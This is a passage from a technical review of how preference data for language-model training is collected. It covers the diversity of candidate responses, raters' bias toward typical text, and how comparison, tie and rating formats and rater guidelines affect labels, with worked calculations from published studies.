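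Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supply a human baseline, though for different prompts. They gave 23 open-weight models 390 prompts, in 13 languages, that volunteers had already answered. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and the models' answers were roughly four times as long. The researchers checked that length did not explain the result for answers from the same model, but reported no such check for answers from different models. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than the models'.

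Models therefore do seem to repeat one another more than people do, though how much more is still uncertain. The dispute matters less for someone collecting preferences, because a rater sees only four responses, not the pool of 750 in which Schaeffer and colleagues found a long tail. If 80.5% of metaphors mention a river, four independent draws will all mention one in about 42% of sets.

Their own experiments also suggest that changing the prompt could help. They tried five rewordings, such as asking for a metaphor that avoids clichés or telling the model that it is a poet known for startling images. All five made the embeddings more diverse. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of classifiable responses, down from 48%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the team did not test whether quality suffered.

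The evidence for adding more models is mixed. The figures from Davey and colleagues imply that switching models adds more variety than sampling one model again. But Liu and colleagues found little benefit from pooling answers from different models. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the best possible total. On requests from real users, the best single model scored 23.8% and the best two together 25.6%. On a smaller curated set, pooling lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%. Picking the best model for each request would have given 33.0% and 59.6% on the two sets, but a collector doesn't know in advance which model that is. The reward model that scored quality may also mark down unusual answers.

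### The Community Alignment study

Embedding similarity only roughly indicates whether a set of responses includes the one a particular person wants. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this more directly, using two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (such as religion, family ties and deference to authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (which stress economic and physical security) to self-expression values (which stress autonomy, tolerance and participation).

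The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses to each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four. One was its default response, and the other three were hand-picked, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

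The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to place each answer on the same dimensions. On the hand-picked responses, GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. People's preferences varied widely within every country. In English, almost all of the models' answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, a region that contained only 41% of the human scores. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of answers.

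The study then compared sampling methods by coverage, the share of four-response sets that contain at least one response expressing a given value. Averaged over the models, temperature sampling covered traditional values in 15% of sets and survival values in 30%. Negatively correlated sampling raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Matching that coverage with independent draws would take at least 23 responses per set for traditional values and 9 for survival values. The actual set sizes needed are probably larger, because some prompts almost never elicit such a response.

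#### Training on the different candidate sets

To test whether wider coverage helps a model learn, the researchers built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The candidate responses in the first came from one model at temperature 1, in the second from PRISM's original 21 models, and in the third from one model with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o labeled the data in place of human raters, picking the response that best expressed a given value. The researchers then used four methods to adapt two Llama models to these choices, and GPT-4o judged how often each adapted model expressed the value better than the original did.

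The table gives these win rates for direct preference optimization, first for the 8-billion-parameter model and then for the 70-billion-parameter model. A rate of 50% means that training did not improve the model.

| Value to be learned | One model, temperature 1 | 21 models, temperature 1 | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% / 51.0% | 52.7% / 51.9% | 70.1% / 64.0% |
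| Traditional | 48.9% / 49.8% | 56.3% / 52.9% | 81.2% / 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% / 59.0% | 63.2% / 61.5% | 95.8% / 87.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% / 58.1% | 61.6% / 60.0% | 80.8% / 85.2% |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning results as a rise from near chance to about 70–90%. This is roughly right for three of the values, but secular-rational values reached only 55% to 70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned towards those values. Negatively correlated sampling from one model beat sampling from 21 models in all but one of 32 comparisons. The exception used the smaller model without fine-tuning, with ten examples of survival values in its prompt.

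The results for direct preference optimization are also easier to interpret than those for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning runs, models trained on temperature-sampled candidates tended to collapse into refusals, so the researchers often gave them a KL penalty up to eight times as strong. The stronger penalty alone would have kept those models closer to their starting point.

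A bigger limitation here is that GPT-4o did the labelling, using a definition of the value to look for. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a preference from varied candidates if the labels express it consistently, but leaves untested whether people would label such candidates consistently and without favouring the familiar.

The study also measured coverage of values rather than typicality, and it did not compute the log-probability of the responses. Models seldom produce traditional replies to these prompts, which suggests that such replies are less typical. But a reply can express values that models seldom express and still use typical wording, as when a religious message of condolence consists entirely of stock phrases.

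#### The dataset

The researchers then collected a dataset of human preferences, also called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of these comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM contains 27,172 comparisons. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response from Llama. In later turns, all four responses were negatively correlated. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

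### How often people chose the default response

Survey participants often picked Llama's default response over all three hand-picked ones, a result that bears more directly on typicality. They did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues left these choices out of their main analysis because the default usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, which unbalanced the set. Including them shifts preferences towards self-expression, though many people in every country stay on the survival side.

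A default response is what the model writes when nobody asks for a particular slant, so it is probably the most typical of the four. Could typicality bias explain its popularity? If the four responses were equally good, and the default were more typical than each of the others by g nats per token, then extending the Bradley-Terry formula to four options gives its share as

1 / (1 + 3 · exp(−αg))

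If α is 0.57, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimate, typicality bias alone could explain India's 35% only with a gap of about 0.8 nats. Explaining the American figure would take a gap of 2.7 nats, more than four times the standard deviation of the gaps in the HelpSteer pairs behind that estimate. Gaps that large are unlikely between short responses by the same model, so raters must have had another reason to prefer the default, at least in the United States. They may have preferred it because it answered the question without pushing values that the user hadn't asked about.

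Translation complicates the comparison between countries. Most participants outside the United States read professional translations of the responses, which could have lost some of the default's familiar phrasing. That would fit the high American figure, but half of the Indian participants also read the responses in English, and India had the lowest figure.

### Variety gives typicality more to decide

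If two equally good responses differ by 0.2 nats per token in average log-probability, as near-copies might, raters will prefer the more typical one 53% of the time when α is 0.57. With a gap of 1.2 nats, they will prefer it 66% of the time. These gaps are illustrative, since no published work appears to have measured typicality gaps under different sampling methods. But any method that brings in less predictable responses will tend to widen the gap.

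The raters are equally biased in both cases, because α is the same, but in the second case it acts on a larger difference. This can still distort the labels seriously when people's real preference is mild. If unbiased raters would choose the unusual response 60% of the time, a gap of 1.2 nats lowers that to 43%, so the majority chooses the wrong response. If they would choose it 80% of the time, biased raters still do so 67% of the time. With candidates this varied, the labels still show strong preferences for unusual responses, but the bias reverses any such preference weaker than about 66%.

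Whether variety is worth the stronger effect of the bias depends partly on how much it adds to coverage. If an unusual response competes with three typical ones of equal quality, it would win 25% of the time without typicality bias. With a gap of 0.2 nats it wins 23% of the time, and with a gap of 1.2 nats, 14%. Based on the coverage figures for traditional values, suppose temperature sampling includes such a response in 15% of sets and negatively correlated sampling includes one in 60%. The unusual response then wins in about 3.4% of all sets under temperature sampling with the small gap, and in about 8.6% under negatively correlated sampling with the large gap, which is two and a half times as many.

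It also increases losses from about 12% of all sets to 51%, and a reward model learns from losses too. A reward model trained on near-identical candidates has little evidence about unusual responses, so it has to extrapolate. Training on varied candidates lets it predict more reliably how raters judge unusual responses, including the bias in those judgments.

Varied candidates still seem the better choice, because a collector can partly correct a bias in recorded choices but cannot correct for comparisons that raters never made. The correction involves estimating the bias and subtracting some of it from the reward, which may also remove some real quality that goes with predictable text.

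### Matching candidates on quality and length

A collector can reduce the drawbacks of variety by making the candidates alike in everything except the difference of interest. Length is the easiest property to match. All the responses in the five-country survey were two or three sentences long because the prompts that generated them asked for that. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which benchmarks judges' biases, similarly controlled for length when selecting pairs from a human preference dataset to study any bias other than length. Asking for a fixed length and discarding sets that miss it takes almost no effort.

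The openings of candidate responses need the same care, because Lambert warns of prefix bias, in which the first words of a response disproportionately affect the rater's choice. Asking a model for diverse values can easily produce conspicuous openings. In the procrastination example, one of Llama's replies began "As someone who values productivity", which is an odd thing for a chatbot to say and might lose votes regardless of what follows.

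Quality is harder to match. For the survey, the researchers chose sets in which the responses looked clearly distinct and equally plausible, which was manageable for 60 prompts. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves and waited for the model to answer, so nobody could vet those sets by hand. Public comparison sites have the same difficulty. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare models, notes that the style of an answer is hard to separate from genuine preference when users can ask anything, and that a faster response may seem more fluent or reliable. Drawing candidates from many models therefore also calls for caution, since the models may differ in style and speed while expressing much the same values.

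A reward model could screen responses at scale, but using one to match quality can conceal the bias. Suppose the reward model has the same typicality weight as the raters, 0.57. If it gives equal scores to two responses that differ in typicality by 1.2 nats, the less typical one must actually be better by 0.57 × 1.2, or about 0.68 log-odds. The raters' bias cancels this advantage exactly, so they split evenly between the two. The collector would see a typicality rate of 50% and conclude there was no bias, when unbiased raters would have chosen the less typical response 66% of the time. It is safer to check separately for factual errors, contradictions and failure to follow the prompt, preferably using people who don't also choose between the responses.

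Even perfect matching on quality and length does not change α. In a well-matched pair with a typicality gap of 1.2 nats, raters still prefer the more typical response 66% of the time. Matching keeps unusual responses from losing because they are broken or rambling. It also gives typicality more influence over the labels, so matched pairs are good for measuring the bias but less suitable as the only training data.

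For training data, it makes sense to match on typicality as well. A collector could generate a dozen varied responses to each prompt, discard the faulty ones, and score the rest with a base model. The collector would then choose four that express different ideas but score within, say, 0.3 nats of one another. At that gap, the more typical response wins a matched pair only 54% of the time. This should work best for advice and explanations, where an unusual idea can appear in plain words. In a one-line joke, the surprise is often in the wording, so a limit on the gap would exclude the best candidates.

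Nobody appears to have tested this procedure, but the Community Alignment dataset offers an easy first step. In its opening turns, raters see a default response beside three negatively correlated ones, and many prompts have ten or more raters. An analyst could compute each response's log-probability as a measure of typicality, then model raters' choices using typicality, length and whether the response was the default. If the default still has a large advantage after controlling for typicality and length, raters like something else about it, and narrowing the typicality gaps will not remove that advantage.

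## Choosing between comparisons and ratings

A rater who finds two jokes equally funny can record a tie only if the form allows it. Otherwise, the rater has to choose based on something other than quality, which may be familiar wording. The format of the question therefore affects how many labels typicality bias can decide, even with the same raters and responses.

### Five ways to ask

| Format | What the rater does |
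|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two responses |
| Choice with a tie option | Picks one response or marks the two as equal |
| Graded preference | Picks one response and says how much better it is, with or without a tie option |
| Separate ratings | Scores one response at a time on a fixed scale |
| Side-by-side ratings | Scores two responses while looking at both |

A forced choice records which response a rater prefers, but not how strongly. A tie option lets raters express indifference, and a graded preference lets them express strength. None of these formats records whether either response is good, since a rater can prefer one of two terrible answers.

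Ratings record a level, but people use scales differently. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. They argue that a few ratings are enough to place an item roughly, while comparisons are better at ordering items that are close. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly, since 50 responses need 50 ratings but form 1,225 pairs. Goldberger and Rudi therefore suggest rating first and then comparing the leading items. The drawback is that this concentrates comparisons on responses of similar quality, where typicality has the most influence.

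Many collections combine ratings and comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two responses side by side on helpfulness and four other qualities, each on a five-point scale. The same raters then chose among six graded options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equally good, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look harder at small differences.

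In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. They may have noticed real differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record, or they may have shared a liking for the more familiar response. The paper does not separate these two explanations.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines typically exclude ties, forcing annotators to choose, and that no substantial preference dataset then included annotated ties.

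### What a tie option can do

Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs the responses are equally good, and that raters who must choose pick the more typical one 60% of the time. An α of 0.57 would produce this rate at a typicality gap of about 0.7 nats. In the other 40 pairs, one response is plainly better, and in half of them it is also the more typical one. Under forced choice, the more typical response then wins 36 of the equal pairs and 20 of the others, for a typicality rate of 56%.

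With a tie button, raters might mark 40 of the equal pairs as ties. If the collector drops those pairs, 20 equal pairs remain, and the typical response wins 12 of them. Adding the 20 typical winners from the clear pairs gives 32 out of 60, or about 53%.

This result assumes that raters mark ties without regard to typicality. But someone who feels drawn to the familiar response may not notice that the pair is a tie. A common model of ties, by Rao and Kupper, allows for this. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, including any typicality bias, then

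P(y₁ wins) = 1 / (1 + ν · exp(−Δ)) and P(y₂ wins) = 1 / (1 + ν · exp(Δ))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter ν, which is at least 1, sets how readily raters call ties. With ν = 3, the value that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* uses, two responses with equal scores tie half the time. A wide gap makes a tie less likely, so the pairs with the strongest pull towards one response are the least likely to end as ties.

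Even when every equal pair has the same pull, as in the example, the tie button helps less under this model. Setting ν to about 5.3 produces the same 40 ties, but the 20 remaining verdicts go to the typical response 66% of the time, and the typicality rate falls only to about 55%. In the worst case, raters mark as ties only the pairs they would otherwise have split evenly. The button then removes 20 wins for typical responses and 20 for unusual ones, and the rate rises to 60%.

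| How raters use the tie button | Rate if the collector drops ties | Rate if a tie counts as half a win for each side |
|---|---|---|
| No button | 56% | 56% |
| For 40 equal pairs, regardless of typicality | 53% | 52% |
| For 40 equal pairs, as in Rao and Kupper's model | 55% | 53% |
| Only for 40 pairs they would have split evenly | 60% | 56% |

Counting ties as half a win is the better way to compare protocols, because both arms then keep all 100 pairs. In the last row, this method correctly shows no benefit from the tie button, which removed none of the biased labels.

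Forced choice can also weaken the evidence about quality. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if raters consider some responses tied but the form doesn't let them say so, the reward model learns the wrong strength of preference. Suppose raters would choose one response 30% of the time, choose the other 10% of the time, and call a tie the remaining 60%. Under Rao and Kupper's model, which allows ties, the score gap is 0.68. If the form forces a choice and raters break ties at random, the split becomes 60 to 40, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model infers a gap of only 0.41.

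*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* assumes that ties are broken at random. Typicality bias makes the distortion worse, because tie-breaking then favours familiar responses as well as understating the real difference in quality. Both effects increase the weight of typicality relative to quality in the trained model.

Taking a majority vote can strengthen the lean towards typical responses. If three independent raters each break a tie towards the typical response 60% of the time, their majority does so 65% of the time, and the typicality rate in the example rises from 56% to 59%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a stricter rule. They averaged the three most similar graded preferences and excluded pairs whose average rounded to zero, which was 22% of the sample. When all three preferences are slight, this rule keeps only the pairs on which the raters agree. Three raters with a 60%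 lean would agree on 28% of ties, so the rule would discard most ties, but 77% of those it kept would go to the typical response.

Graded preferences can reduce the influence of near-ties without discarding them. If raters in the example call the winner "better" in the 40 clear pairs and "slightly better" in the 60 equal ones, and "better" gets twice the weight in training, the weighted typicality rate is 54%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested this kind of weighting, though not its effect on typicality. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of preference raised their reward model's score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, from 91.5 to 92.7.

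### How far comparisons and ratings disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. They hired 26 crowdworkers to judge 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen workers rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7, while the other thirteen compared the pairs and could answer "equal". Four people judged each item, and the analysis combined the answers of three of them.

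After converting the ratings into a winner or a tie for each pair, the researchers found that the two formats disagreed in 59.4% of cases. Their introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but the detailed results have these figures the other way round. The full breakdown for people, in percent of all pairs, is:

| Result from separate ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
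|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Response 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Response 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Most of the disagreement between the two formats involves ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner. Choosing winners at random would have produced opposite winners in about half of those pairs.

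Some of the difference in tie rates comes from the forms. Raters comparing responses had instructions to use the "equal" option sparingly, and they called 30.9% of pairs equal. With ratings, no one chose a tie directly, but 40.8% of pairs tied because both responses received the same score.

Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. To measure agreement within the comparison format, Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth rater's answer against the combined answer of the other three. They gave half a point when only one of the two was a tie, and agreement came to 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons by the same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. The two formats therefore matched each other about as well as a single rater matched other raters using the same format. The combined answers of three people should be steadier than one person's, so format may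 still have a real effect, but it is much smaller than one would infer from the 59.4% figure.

The disputed pairs also tended to have closer ratings. The scores differed by 1.58 points on average when the higher-rated response also won the comparison, and by 1.28 when it lost. This modest difference fits the idea that small influences can tip close pairs either way.

In one disputed pair, raters judged two attempts at a fill-in-the-blank question that had to follow strict rules. Two of the three people who compared them chose the longer, stranger attempt, and one called the other "kind of boring in comparison". People who scored the attempts separately gave the longer one a 2, mostly for breaking the rules, and the plainer one a 4. The plainer attempt did worse in the comparison than in the separate ratings. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters giving denser responses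 higher scores but preferring accuracy in comparisons, so this example doesn't support a general rule.

Bansal and colleagues also tried side-by-side ratings, which disagreed with the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing a second response may therefore matter as much as whether the rater enters a number or picks a winner. But ties and differences between raters also contribute to this figure.

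The two formats agree much more closely when the same people use both in one sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. But the raters had just entered the scores and probably wanted to be consistent, and the researchers had already removed the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. So the formats are probably less interchangeable than the 0.90 correlation implies, though the 59.4% figure exaggerates how much they conflict.

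#### The effect on trained models

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Both kinds of feedback came from GPT-3.5 because there was too little human data. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model chose one. People then judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people judged by comparison, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. Selecting responses with a reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and using one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated responses separately, the ratings-trained model produced a slightly larger gain than the comparison-trained one (5.0 points versus 4.3), but a 0.7-point gap on 553 instructions could easily be chance. So matching the training format to the evaluation format has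 a clear advantage for comparisons but not for ratings, at least with human judges.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different reward model, there was a clear advantage to training on the same feedback format used for evaluation, whether that was ratings or comparisons. Under ratings, responses selected by the ratings-trained model won 47.7% of the time, against 42.0% for the comparison-trained model. Under comparisons, the comparison-trained model's selections won 47.3%, against 43.9% for the ratings-trained model's.

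A collector who trains a model on forced choices and then evaluates it with forced choices may overestimate the improvement. If typicality affects both sets of choices, the model will score higher for having learned the bias. It is safer to also evaluate the model in a format that the training data did not use.

### Which format gives steadier answers

Comparisons seem to produce more agreement among experts than ratings do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 art experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers ranked the paintings separately for each expert and measured how similar the rankings were, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697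 for ratings, and the gap tended to be larger on subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

Each expert rated each painting once per quality, but each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons. More judgments make a ranking steadier, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage even when the number of judgments was equal. They also found that comparisons alone could not supply a common scale, so they set one using ratings on which the experts agreed.

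Higher agreement is not evidence of lower bias, though, because five experts who all like conventional compositions will produce very similar rankings. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how typical the paintings were, and comparing paintings takes far less reading than comparing two long answers.

For text, the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that the strength of a preference is worth recording. Participants used a five-point scale that included "about the same". Three days later, they repeated 34 of 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9%), but only 17 of 29 marked "slightly better" (58.6%). With so few choices from ten people, the difference could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat, so 50% is not the right baseline for guessing. The researchers still relied on this pattern when they built and tested their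 reward model on strong preferences only.

If slight preferences are less stable, raters may be deciding them by whatever catches their attention that day, which could include typicality. But a bias that all raters share and that persists from day to day would make choices more repeatable. An analyst could investigate this by calculating typicality rates separately for slight and strong preferences, which requires only the responses and a base model.

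### Do comparisons amplify typicality bias?

Showing two responses side by side draws attention to their differences. An odd phrase may stand out more beside a familiar one than it would alone, and the rater may give its oddness too much weight. Most evidence for this kind of amplification comes from language models acting as judges.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested such judges on 319 pairs built so that one response followed the instruction and the other did not but looked better. They also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary responses. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

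| Judge | Tricky pairs, separate scores | Tricky pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Comparison lowered accuracy on the tricky pairs but raised it on the ordinary ones. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because equal whole-number scores counted as ties on the ordinary pairs. But comparison was also more accurate on another 358 pairs with finer scores and no ties, where GPT-4o was right 93.9% of the time, against 90.2% with separate scores.

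The judges often identified a response's flaw but chose that response anyway. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations from comparisons that ended in a wrong verdict, and 64 of them correctly described the weakness of the worse response. For instance, one instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence, and GPT-3.5 chose a long list of applications over a single robot vacuum cleaner because the list was broader. When it had to assess each response alone before comparing them, its assessment noted that the list had not followed the instruction, and it chose the vacuum cleaner. This two-step procedure raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the tricky pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%, but raised GPT-4o's by only 0.3 points.

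Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a similar effect with four open-weight models as judges. They rewrote the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judge compared the responses, but only 9% when it scored each one separately. On other pairs, where both responses followed every instruction, the judges gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. Separate scoring may therefore be less affected by style partly because it misses small differences of any kind.

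There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to people. Neither team tested human raters, and Jeong and colleagues base the human analogy on psychology experiments from the 1970s about complex choices. People are also more willing to call a tie. Bansal and colleagues' crowdworkers did so in 30.9% of comparisons, though on different pairs. People seem less sensitive to response order, too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a gap of about 5 points, while Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite order effects of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

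Model judges also have their own preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite studies in which model judges of creative writing favored a typically AI style and agreed poorly with professional writers. Also, the tricky pairs exploited features such as length and confident tone, which can make a response either more or less predictable.

#### Evidence from people

In the nearest human experiments, Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015), in *Everything's Relative?*, showed people line drawings of everyday objects for less than half a second each. Some drawings were clear and others were overlaid with visual noise. In one experiment, 32 people saw only clear drawings and another 32 saw only noisy ones. The first group found their drawings easier to perceive than the second group did, but did not like them more. In a second experiment, 33 people saw both kinds and rated the clear drawings about one point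 higher on a seven-point liking scale.

Ease thus seems to increase liking when there is contrast. But participants in both experiments rated one drawing at a time, so the contrast came from the other drawings in the session. This suggests that separate ratings may offer little protection if raters see familiar and unusual responses in the same batch. Forster and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to more complex material, and a paragraph takes much longer to judge than a drawing.

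Research on questionnaires gives a reason not to assume that comparisons always make bias worse. *CurmElo*, which describes a forced-choice ranking method, summarises psychometric research in which forced choice was less biased than rating scales, but also less reliable. That research concerns biases in how people answer questions, often about themselves, and these may have little to do with a preference for familiar wording.

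Existing preference data do not support strong amplification either. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated the bias in HelpSteer from ratings, while the human comparisons in TL;DR had the lowest typicality rates of their four datasets. The bias can therefore appear without comparisons, and comparisons do not always produce a high rate, but neither finding isolates the effect of the format.

The format can also change the measured bias by changing the noise. When one person rates both responses, subtracting the scores cancels out that person's general generosity, but when different people rate them, differences in their generosity add noise. If this noise doubled the variance of the difference, a 60% preference for typical responses would appear as about 57%, even though the raters were just as biased. As with careless raters, analysts can guard against this by comparing the effect of typicality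 with that of a known difference in quality.

The *HelpSteer2-Preference* data would allow such a test, because the same raters gave scores and graded preferences for more than 7,000 pairs. An analyst could predict the difference in helpfulness scores from the differences in typicality, correctness and length, and then predict the graded preference from the same three variables. If typicality has more weight relative to correctness in the second regression, asking for a choice has amplified the bias. The test would not capture any effect of showing the responses together, since the raters saw both responses when scoring as well as when choosing.

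### Which format to use

For stories, jokes and advice, where many pairs are close, a graded preference with a tie option seems the best default. It keeps the direct contrast that helps people order similar responses, and it records which verdicts were marginal. The collector should store ties as ties rather than drop them. In training, a tie can count as half a win for each response, which trains the reward model to score the familiar and the unusual response about equally. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* describes two versions of direct preference optimization that learn from ties.

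It may also help to have raters score each response before choosing between them, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The scores would record whether either response was good, and the extra step resembles the one that improved GPT-3.5's judgments on tricky pairs. However, scoring takes more time per pair, and nobody has tested whether it makes people less likely to choose the familiar response.

When one answer is clearly better, as with many factual questions, the choice between comparisons and ratings affects typicality bias less, because annotators have few ties to break by favoring the more typical answer. Separate ratings are then reasonable if the collector needs an absolute measure of quality, for example to exclude responses that are too poor to train on.

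## Writing instructions and scoring criteria for raters

A question such as "Which joke is better?" leaves raters to decide what "better" means. If the instructions never mention originality, raters have no particular reason to credit a joke for being new, and they may choose the more familiar of two equally good jokes. Data collectors can ask raters to judge originality or warn them about typicality bias.

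### What published guidelines ask for

Anthropic's early instructions were among the loosest. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes crowdworkers choosing "the more helpful and honest response" of two. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what helpfulness meant. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. This encouraged workers to write interesting prompts, but not to prefer interesting responses.

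OpenAI gave raters more detail for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes extracts from the instructions for the final evaluations, in which raters checked that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Examples of helpful behaviour included writing in clear language and not rambling. One sample task was to write a story about a wise frog, yet none of the examples of good behaviour concerned originality. In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This test suits an email better than a story, because people usually want customer service to be predictable.

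In a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI explicitly asked raters to judge typicality. Models continued the start of a sentence, and raters gave a high "continuity" score to text they "wouldn't be at all surprised" to see next on the internet. The criterion suited the test because the models' task was to continue the sentence plausibly, and the scores were for evaluation rather than training. But using the same criterion to collect preference data would make typicality part of the definition of quality.

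Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published much longer guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, building on those for HelpSteer2-Preference. Raters scored each response for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then chose between the two responses. Originality has no score of its own, but a rater could credit it under overall helpfulness, which covers any relevant quality that the other scores miss. The clarity score may count against originality, because raters had to flag awkward phrasing and changes of style, and a response earned full marks only if its train of thought or story was easy to follow.

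Wang, Zeng and colleagues evidently thought creativity mattered. They gave it as an example of a story quality that no program can easily verify. They also included it in the prompt for an AI judge they trained on the same data, although the human raters had no instruction to consider it.

Under their guidelines, raters should also slightly prefer the shorter response when two seem tied. Typicality has the most influence on close pairs, so a rule for deciding them could matter more than the list of qualities. This rule may even favour the less typical response, since longer responses tend to have higher average log-probabilities per token. Nobody appears to have measured its effect.

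Some evidence suggests that raters notice what the guidelines emphasise. Raters of programming answers, who had extra instructions to check that code contained enough comments, mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their written reasons, compared with 31.3% for raters of general prompts. The tasks and raters also differed, so the instructions may explain only part of the gap.

### What one overall score leaves out

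Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, examined how well an overall score reflects specific faults. They collected 900 texts, some written by four language models and others taken from existing human writing. The texts summarised news, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked the texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important.

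A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals had the largest effect, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material had much smaller ones. The four kinds of error with no measurable effect were also the rarest, each appearing in less than 1% of texts.

People may care less about factual errors than about refusals, or they may miss the errors. A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that they miss many. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively, then carefully checked a smaller sample themselves and compared their error counts with the crowdworkers'. The table gives the share of texts, excluding refusals, marked as containing a factual error.

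| Style of the text | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, even though the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so their percentages have margins of error of around 10 points, but the gap for assertive texts is too wide to be explained by chance. The error-checking instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but telling raters to do something laborious evidently doesn't guarantee that they will do it.

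The study shows that an easily noticed feature of style can affect even a judgment about facts. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, though better answers may just sound more assertive. However, assertive writing isn't the same as typical writing, and the study did not measure log-probability.

#### Separate scores and their weights

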